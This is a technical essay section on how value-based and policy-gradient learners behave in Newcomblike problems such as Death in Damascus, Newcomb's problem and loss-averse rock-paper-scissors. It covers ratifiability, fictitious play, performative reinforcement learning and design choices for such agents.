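
### Settling in Asymmetric Death in Damascus

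Softmax agents do settle in many simpler problems. Bell and colleagues tested them on Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5p and Damascus is worth 10p. Both are worth 6.67 when p is two thirds. Going to Aleppo with this probability is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and it is also optimal. It is easy to tell apart from the even mix that any softmax agent produces at high temperatures.

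The temperature at step n was n^−α (here α sets the speed of cooling and is not the learning rate). After 5,000 steps, they counted a run as converged if its estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. They ran 20,000 agents at each value of α, and 510,000 at each of the finely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55. Agents converged reliably when cooling was slow enough. The graph of success against α has a kink at 0.5, which they found repeatedly and didn't explain. One plausible reason is that the random error in an average of n rewards shrinks roughly as n^−0.5. If the temperature falls faster than that, chance differences between the estimates are enough to make the agent choose one city almost every time.

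An agent that reduces its exploration too fast can get stuck in Aleppo. If it meets Death on its first few visits to Damascus, it gives Damascus a low score. Aleppo always gives a reward of at least 5, so the agent keeps going there and soon almost never tries Damascus, which would now give a reward of 10. The threshold of 5.5 separates these agents, whose estimate for Aleppo is near 5, from those that have found the mixed policy.

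### Settling on frequencies

An agent whose policy never converges may still divide its time between the actions in stable proportions. Theorems 7 to 9 restrict those proportions for agents that almost always take the action with the highest estimate, as ε-greedy agents do when ε shrinks to zero. Bell and colleagues prove these results only for problems with a single state.

Under Theorem 7, the actions that keep a positive share of the agent's time must each give the same reward when the agent takes that action all the time. Theorem 8 adds that if there are several such actions, then while the agent is mainly taking any one of them, some other action must be at least as good, because otherwise the agent would never leave it. Theorem 9 concerns an action that the agent tries infinitely often but whose share falls to zero. If the agent spreads its exploration naturally, then either the action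 gives no more reward than the main actions when the agent tries it alongside at least one of them, or it gives less reward than they do once the agent switches to it.

In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, an agent that always goes to Damascus earns 0 and an agent that always goes to Aleppo earns 5. These rewards differ, so by Theorem 7 only one city can keep a positive share of the agent's choices in the limit. Theorem 9 rules out Damascus, because an agent settled there would earn 10 when it tried Aleppo and still earn 5 after switching to it. The only possible limit is therefore to go to Aleppo almost all the time, which earns 5 on average, compared with 6.67 for the ratifiable mix.

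If the agent's estimates are plain averages, this would happen as follows. Each time the agent tries Damascus while mostly going to Aleppo, it earns 10. When its average for Damascus rises above 5, it switches to Damascus, Death follows, and it earns 0 until the average falls below 5 again. About half its visits to Damascus are then exploratory and earn 10, and the other half earn 0. Both kinds of visit become rare as exploration becomes rare.

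In Newcomb's problem, the same pattern can benefit the agent. Suppose the agent has a long record of taking one box and earning 10. It earns 15 when it tries both boxes, so it sometimes switches to taking both, but then it earns only 5 and soon switches back. It can take one box nearly every time, although its policy never converges to doing so. An agent that starts out taking both boxes can keep taking both, because it earns nothing when it tries one box.

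### Learners that go round in circles

Even the frequencies of the agent's actions may fail to settle. In loss-averse rock, paper, scissors, the opponent chooses each action with the same probability as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The payoffs resemble those of Gallow's three boxes, except that a loss is ten times the size of a win. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each action with probability 1/3, which has an expected payoff of (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3.

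Bell and colleagues ran five softmax agents with temperature 1/log t at step t, and five ε-greedy agents with ε fixed at 0.01. The softmax agents' probability of playing rock showed no sign of converging. The share of past games in which the ε-greedy agents played rock kept rising and falling, with longer and longer periods. Theorems 7 to 9 rule out settling on a single action here, but they don't rule out stable mixtures. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slow-cooling softmax agents never converge to a policy in this game and that even the action frequencies of ε-greedy agents never converge, but they couldn't prove either claim.

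Game theorists have studied a similar process, fictitious play, since Brown introduced it around 1950. At each step, each player takes the best action against the other's record of past play. If the frequencies of the players' actions converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. The players may still pick each action without randomizing, so this resembles convergence of frequencies more than convergence of a policy. In a version of Death in Damascus where Death also learns from the record and wins whatever the man loses, both players' frequencies approach an even split without either player randomizing.

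Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, trace the main results on when fictitious play converges. Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Miyasawa proved in 1961 that it also converges in two-player games where each player has two actions, but only under a particular rule for breaking ties. Monderer and Sela showed in 1996 that it can fail to converge in these games under other rules. Shapley published the first counterexample to convergence in 1964, a game with three actions per player. Play that starts near that game's only equilibrium spirals away towards a cycle of six combinations of actions, as Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) describe in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*.

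*Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) proves a theorem about fictitious play that applies to loss-averse rock, paper, scissors. The theorem concerns a large population whose members are repeatedly paired and respond to the population's past play. In games of this type, the players' beliefs move away from the mixed equilibrium and approach a triangle around it if the equilibrium's expected payoff is lower than a draw's, as it is here. With these payoffs, each action's share of past play peaks at about 90% before the players switch to the action that beats it. Each run of one action eventually lasts about ten times as long as the previous run, because the growing record of past play takes longer to outweigh.

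This supports the conjecture without proving it, because a fictitious player scores all three actions against the whole record, while an ε-greedy learner's score for rock comes mostly from periods when it was mainly playing rock. Cycling can also occur when players don't always choose the single best reply. *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation* (Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, 1995) showed that time averages approach the same kind of cycle under a smoother process, in which each action's probability grows or shrinks gradually according to how its payoff compares with the average.

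Benaïm and colleagues also found that when players give recent experience more weight, much as a learner with a constant learning rate does, their beliefs still cycle, but at a steady speed. The long-run shares of the actions can therefore converge. In loss-averse rock, paper, scissors, these shares come close to one third each. The players earn about 0 a game, while the even mix earns −3, so they haven't learned the even mix, although an observer who saw only the totals might conclude that they had.

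Even when convergence is certain, it can be very slow. Bell and colleagues noticed that their agents were often slow to converge for such simple problems, and had no theorem to explain it. For fictitious play in zero-sum games, Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t steps. Wang disproved this in 2025, and *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that for any fixed power of t, however small, there are games in which convergence is slower, even without ties. Players may also never settle on one equilibrium when there are many. In *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, Moon (2026) proves that in some zero-sum games a player's record gets ever closer to the set of equilibria without converging to any single one, however the players break ties.

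## Do the policies that learners settle on earn the most, and can learners be built to do better?

A value-based learner that keeps exploring can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. Such a policy may earn as much as any other, slightly less, or far less. Bell and colleagues note that optimal policies are not always ratifiable, but they don't calculate how much less a ratifiable policy earns, so the comparisons below apply simple algebra to their payoffs and to those of Khan and Gallow.

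### What a ratifiable policy gives up

| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policy | Its reward | Optimal policy | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Even mix | 5 | Even mix | 5 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo two thirds of the time | 6.67 | The same | 6.67 |
| Death in Damascus, fleeing costs 1 | Flee 45% of the time | 4.5 | Flee 47.5% of the time | 4.5125 |
| Newcomb's problem | Always both boxes | 5 | Always one box | 10 |
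| Loss-averse rock, paper, scissors | Even mix | −3 | Any single action | 0 |
| Near-even problem | Always the better action | −24 | The better action 50.5% of the time | 0.5025 |

In Newcomb's problem, the ratifiable policy earns the least. In the near-even problem, which comes from Bell and colleagues, the best policy chooses the better action 50.5% of the time. If x is the probability of the better action, that action gives 1 − 100(x − ½)² and the other gives −100(x − ½)². The better action always gives 1 more, so a learner that follows this difference ends up at x = 1, where the squared term lowers its reward by 25. Replacing the 100 with a larger number can make the loss as large as you like, so there is no general limit on how much less a ratifiable policy can earn than the best policy.

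When fleeing costs 1, the man loses very little by settling on the ratifiable mix. If he flees with probability f, and Death's forecast matches it, he earns (1 − f) × 10f + f × (9 − 10f), or 19f − 20f². This peaks at 47.5%, slightly above the ratifiable 45% where deliberation settles. Fleeing slightly more often than 45% has two effects. It replaces some stays with flights, which makes no difference because both are worth 4.5. It also makes Death more likely to be in Aleppo, which helps the man when he stays and hurts him when he flees. In any two-city problem of this kind, the second effect changes his earnings at the ratifiable mix at a rate of b − c as f rises, where b is the value of surviving by staying and c the value of surviving by fleeing. Here that is 10 − 9, so he gains by fleeing more. The ratifiable and optimal mixes coincide only when surviving is worth the same either way,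 as in Asymmetric Death in Damascus, whatever dying is worth in each city.

In loss-averse rock, paper, scissors, the opponent samples its move from the agent's own policy, so wins and losses are equally likely, and a game that isn't a draw earns (1 − 10)/2, or −4.5, on average. The even mix is the worst policy because it makes draws least likely, while an agent that always plays rock always draws. Bell and colleagues' ε-greedy agents never settled in this game. But at each step they played one action with probability 0.99, which earns about −0.09 a game, far more than they would have earned by converging.

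### A learner that faces Gallow's switch

Gallow's chooser pays an assistant $60 to fetch box B instead of A. Suppose a learner faces this offer many times and sticks with A with probability a, and the predictor knows a but not which choice the learner will draw next. Switching is always worth $10 more than sticking, as it was for the chooser, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to pay every time. A value-based learner that keeps exploring and converges learns to do that. But a policy earns −60(1 − a) a round on average, so always paying loses $60 a round, while never paying breaks even.

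The result depends on what the predictor foresees. In Gallow's version, the predictor foresees which box you end up with. Sticking then earns $0 on average and switching loses $60, whatever the policy, so the learner stops paying to switch. A value-based learner's score for an action includes whatever the action is evidence for. The learner therefore comes to act like an evidential decision theorist if the predictor foresees its acts, and like a causal decision theorist if the predictor foresees only its policy.

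### Does it matter that the optimum rewards predictability?

Causalists can reply to the figures for Newcomb's problem, as they usually do, that the optimal policy shows which agents the predictor favours rather than which agents choose well. This reply is weaker for the $60 switch, because the fee accounts for the whole loss.

A designer can accept the causalist's reply and still install the one-boxing policy. If the predictor reads the program after the designer has written it, the designer's choice causes the prediction. Installing one-boxing then has a causal expected utility of 10 and installing two-boxing has 5, so causal and evidential theorists should agree about what to install. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) also evaluates choice from outside the agent, measuring a decision theory's performance by what would happen if something such as education or policy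 imposed that theory on a population. The causalist's reply applies to the designer too if the predictor has already acted, perhaps after studying an earlier version of the program, because the designer then has no more influence over the boxes than the agent has.

### Stable policies and optimal ones

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studied much the same kind of environment as an engineering problem. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the fixed environment that its own deployment produces. The natural way to find one is repeated retraining, which means deploying a policy, finding the best policy for the resulting environment as if it were fixed, deploying that policy, and repeating the process.

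In Newcomb's problem, one round of retraining leads to taking both boxes, and the learner stays there. In Death in Damascus, retraining alternates between always staying and always fleeing, and earns nothing each time. Mandal and colleagues prevent such swings by adding a regulariser, a term in the objective that makes the solution change less abruptly. They prove that retraining with this term converges to a stable policy if the environment doesn't respond too sharply, and that a single gradient step per round is enough. If the term added in Death in Damascus is λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it randomises, the swings die out when λ is above 5 and continue when it is below.

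Stability and ratifiability are nearly the same property. The connection follows from a standard identity, the performance difference lemma. In a fixed environment, the advantage of a rival policy π′ over π is

V(π′) − V(π) = Σ d′(s) × A(s) / (1 − γ)

Here d′(s) is the discounted share of time that the rival spends in state s, and A(s) is how much better the rival's actions in s are than π's, if the agent follows π afterwards. If π is strongly ratifiable in every state, A(s) is never positive. No rival can then do better in the environment that π produces, so π is performatively stable.

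A policy that is ratifiable only in the states it visits may not be stable. Suppose an agent can stop and collect 1, or walk on to a room where the left door gives 0 and the right door gives 3. One policy stops, but would take the left door if it walked on. Given that policy, walking on is worth 0, so stopping is ratifiable. But a policy that walks on and takes the right door earns more unless the discount is steep. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) calls a policy locally stable if it passes a weaker test, which replaces d′(s) with the share of time that π itself spends in each state. The stopping policy passes this test. Bell and colleagues' main theorem has the same limitation, since it guarantees ratifiability only in states that the agent visits infinitely often.

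### Climbing towards the optimal policy

Retraining cannot find the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem because it never compares policies in the different environments they produce. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, make that comparison. Their algorithm shifts the current policy slightly in a random direction and by the same amount in the opposite direction, then measures what each version earns in the environment it produces. The difference gives the slope of the policy's value along that direction, and averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the gradient. In each state, the algorithm then moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way towards the action with the highest estimated slope, while keeping every action's probability above a small minimum.

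A method that improves a policy in small steps can stop at a stationary point that isn't the optimum. Chen and Huang prove that this can't happen if entropy regularisation is strong enough relative to the environment's sensitivity to the policy, and if transitions aren't too sensitive to it. Their algorithm needs roughly 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations, up to a constant factor, to get within ε of the optimum.

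The regulariser also changes which policy counts as optimal. In Newcomb's problem, when λ is 5, the regularised optimum takes one box only 73% of the time and earns 8.66, while the regularised stable policy takes one box 27% of the time and earns 6.34. When λ is 1, both are within one percentage point of the pure policies.

Chen and Huang tested the algorithm in a simulation with five states and four actions, in which the reward for an action equals the probability the policy gives it. Retraining started from the uniform policy and stayed there, because that policy is already stable. Their algorithm also started from the uniform policy but reached a much higher reward. Without the regulariser, the uniform policy earns 0.25 a step and a policy that always takes the same action earns 1.

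The guarantee doesn't cover this experiment. The uniform policy is a flat point by symmetry, and it isn't optimal even with the experiment's regulariser, so the guarantee's condition must fail. The algorithm presumably escaped this point because its steps have a fixed size however small the estimated slope is. It also used about 800,000 policy evaluations, which are easy to run in a simulation. For a fleet of cars, each evaluation would mean putting a new driving style on the road and waiting for other drivers to adjust.

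### Drawing a policy at random

Mandal asks what a learner can achieve if the environment may respond to its policy in any way, including with sudden jumps. The answer involves mixtures of policies, where the learner draws a whole policy at the start of each episode and follows it throughout, and the environment responds to the policy actually drawn.

A mixture of policies differs from a mixed policy, which draws each action separately. Suppose the man draws "always stay" or "always flee" with equal probability. Death sees which one he drew and is waiting for him, so the mixture earns 0. The test for stability keeps Death's movements as they are and puts a single rival policy in the man's place. Death is in each city half the time, so any rival earns 5. Since that is more than 0, the mixture isn't stable, even though it sends the man to each city as often as the even mixed policy does.

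Other mixtures do better. If Death always goes to the likelier city, no single policy is ratifiable. But the man can pick at random, with equal probability, between a policy of staying 51% of the time and one of staying 49%. He then earns 4.9, while a rival policy would earn 5. The gap shrinks to zero as the two policies approach an even split.

Mandal proves that a simple algorithm always finds a locally stable mixture. In each round, it multiplies every action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value and with how often the policy visits the state. The final mixture gives equal weight to every policy deployed, and its gap shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

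Global stability, which tests rivals on the states they would visit themselves, isn't always possible. Mandal's counterexample is a chain of stages, each with one safe action and one that is sometimes fatal. The environment sets which action is safe so as to leave the deployed policy worse off. If there are ten stages and the dangerous action kills 20% of the time, a nearly even policy survives the chain about 35% of the time. Suppose the learner's draws lead the environment to make each action safe half the time. A rival that always takes the first action then survives 55% of the time on average, because whenever that action is safe, it is safe at every stage. The local test misses this advantage because the rival's gains and losses cancel at any single stage. Mandal shows that every mixture leaves a gap in this example. But if the policy can change transitions only within a limited range,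 a similar algorithm reduces the global gap to a level set by that range.

These are results about stability, so they offer no help in Newcomb's problem, where Mandal's algorithm would learn to take both boxes.

### Agents that compare whole policies

An agent that evaluates policies instead of actions avoids the problem in principle. Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent lists candidate policies, calculates the worst expected reward each could have under the hypotheses it considers possible, and picks the policy whose worst expected reward is highest. They tested it on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. One-boxing is optimal if the predictor is more than 55% accurate, and the agent switched to one-boxing at that accuracy. They report that the same approach is optimal in both versions of Death in Damascus.

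But the agent starts out knowing all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it learns nothing during these tests. The worst case is therefore just the expected reward, so any agent that ranked policies by expected reward would have chosen the same ones. Aryal and colleagues show their agent learning in a different problem, but the rewards there don't depend on its policy.

Learning a policy's value from experience can take many games. In the version of Death in Damascus where fleeing reduces the reward by 1, the reward varies by about 5 from one game to the next. Telling a policy worth 4.5125 from one worth 4.5 with reasonable confidence would take over a million games with each. In Newcomb's problem, a handful is enough. Bell and colleagues mention training a network to predict a policy's reward from a description of the policy as a possible shortcut, but they say it remains to be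 seen whether this is practical.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) propose agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else, and so treat their actions as evidence about what others will do. Such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, whereas an agent that reasoned causally would defect. The paper's convergence results require the agent's hypotheses to include the true account of the world and of itself.

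### Policy-gradient training

Bell and colleagues left open what happens to learners that adjust their policy directly. This matters in practice because, as Meulemans and colleagues describe, developers usually turn a pretrained language model into an agent with model-free reinforcement learning, commonly policy-gradient methods.

A standard policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if it earned more than the policy's average. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always earns more than taking one, so training lowers p, the probability of taking one box, even though the policy's value rises with p. A higher p makes the million more likely, but this raises the reward for both actions equally, so it doesn't lead the method to favor either. When fleeing costs 1, a method that adjusts f directly changes it in proportion to 9 − 20f. This is Skyrms's rule for deliberation, and it leads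 to the ratifiable policy, f = 45%. A policy-gradient learner with small steps can therefore settle on a mix that an ε-greedy learner can't hold, but it also fails to account for the policy's effect on the environment. It can also fail to settle in loss-averse rock, paper, scissors, where any small tilt away from the even mix earns more than the even mix does, so training increases the tilt.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the missing part of the gradient, which measures how the environment changes with the policy. The paper proves that a method including this part reaches performatively optimal policies when a softmax function produces the action probabilities. This part is hard to estimate because ordinary training data from one policy contain little information about how the world would respond to another.

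For language models, too little exploration may be the more immediate limit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small models trained first on 9 million puzzle games and then with reinforcement learning on outcomes. When the games contained few examples of switching approach after a failure, reinforcement learning made switching even rarer. The puzzles weren't Newcomblike, but a model that behaves this way could stay with an unratifiable policy, good or bad, because it never tries the alternative.

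### Choices for the designer

A designer first has to decide whether to score actions or policies. Scoring actions takes little computation and does no harm where the environment doesn't respond to the policy, which Bell and colleagues think is true of most of a self-driving car's surroundings. The designer could therefore train the car's ordinary skills by action values and compare whole policies only for the few settings that other people respond to, such as how readily the car gives way.

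What others can learn about an agent matters as much. A one-boxer benefits when the predictor can see its policy. A man avoiding Death needs to hide the result of his next random draw, and the timing of the draw can reveal it. A manufacturer that makes half its cars permanently careful and half permanently aggressive has deployed a mixture of policies if other drivers can tell the cars apart. If each car instead picks a style at random every morning, other drivers can learn only the odds.

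How a designer should handle exploration depends on how they found the policy. A learner that relies on action values should reduce exploration slowly, or it may get stuck in Aleppo. But if the designer chose one-boxing by comparing policies, further learning from action values will undo that choice, because every trial of taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. The designer has to freeze the policy or keep scoring it as a whole.

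A designer should record the policy's probabilities over time as well as the totals for each action. An ε-greedy learner in Damascus with ε at 0.01 cycles between the cities and visits each about equally often, so its totals look like those of the optimal policy. But Death can predict it almost perfectly at each moment, and it earns about 0.2 instead of 5. The designer should also record what the learner earns while it cycles, because cycling can sometimes earn more than the even mix, as it does in loss-averse rock, paper, scissors.
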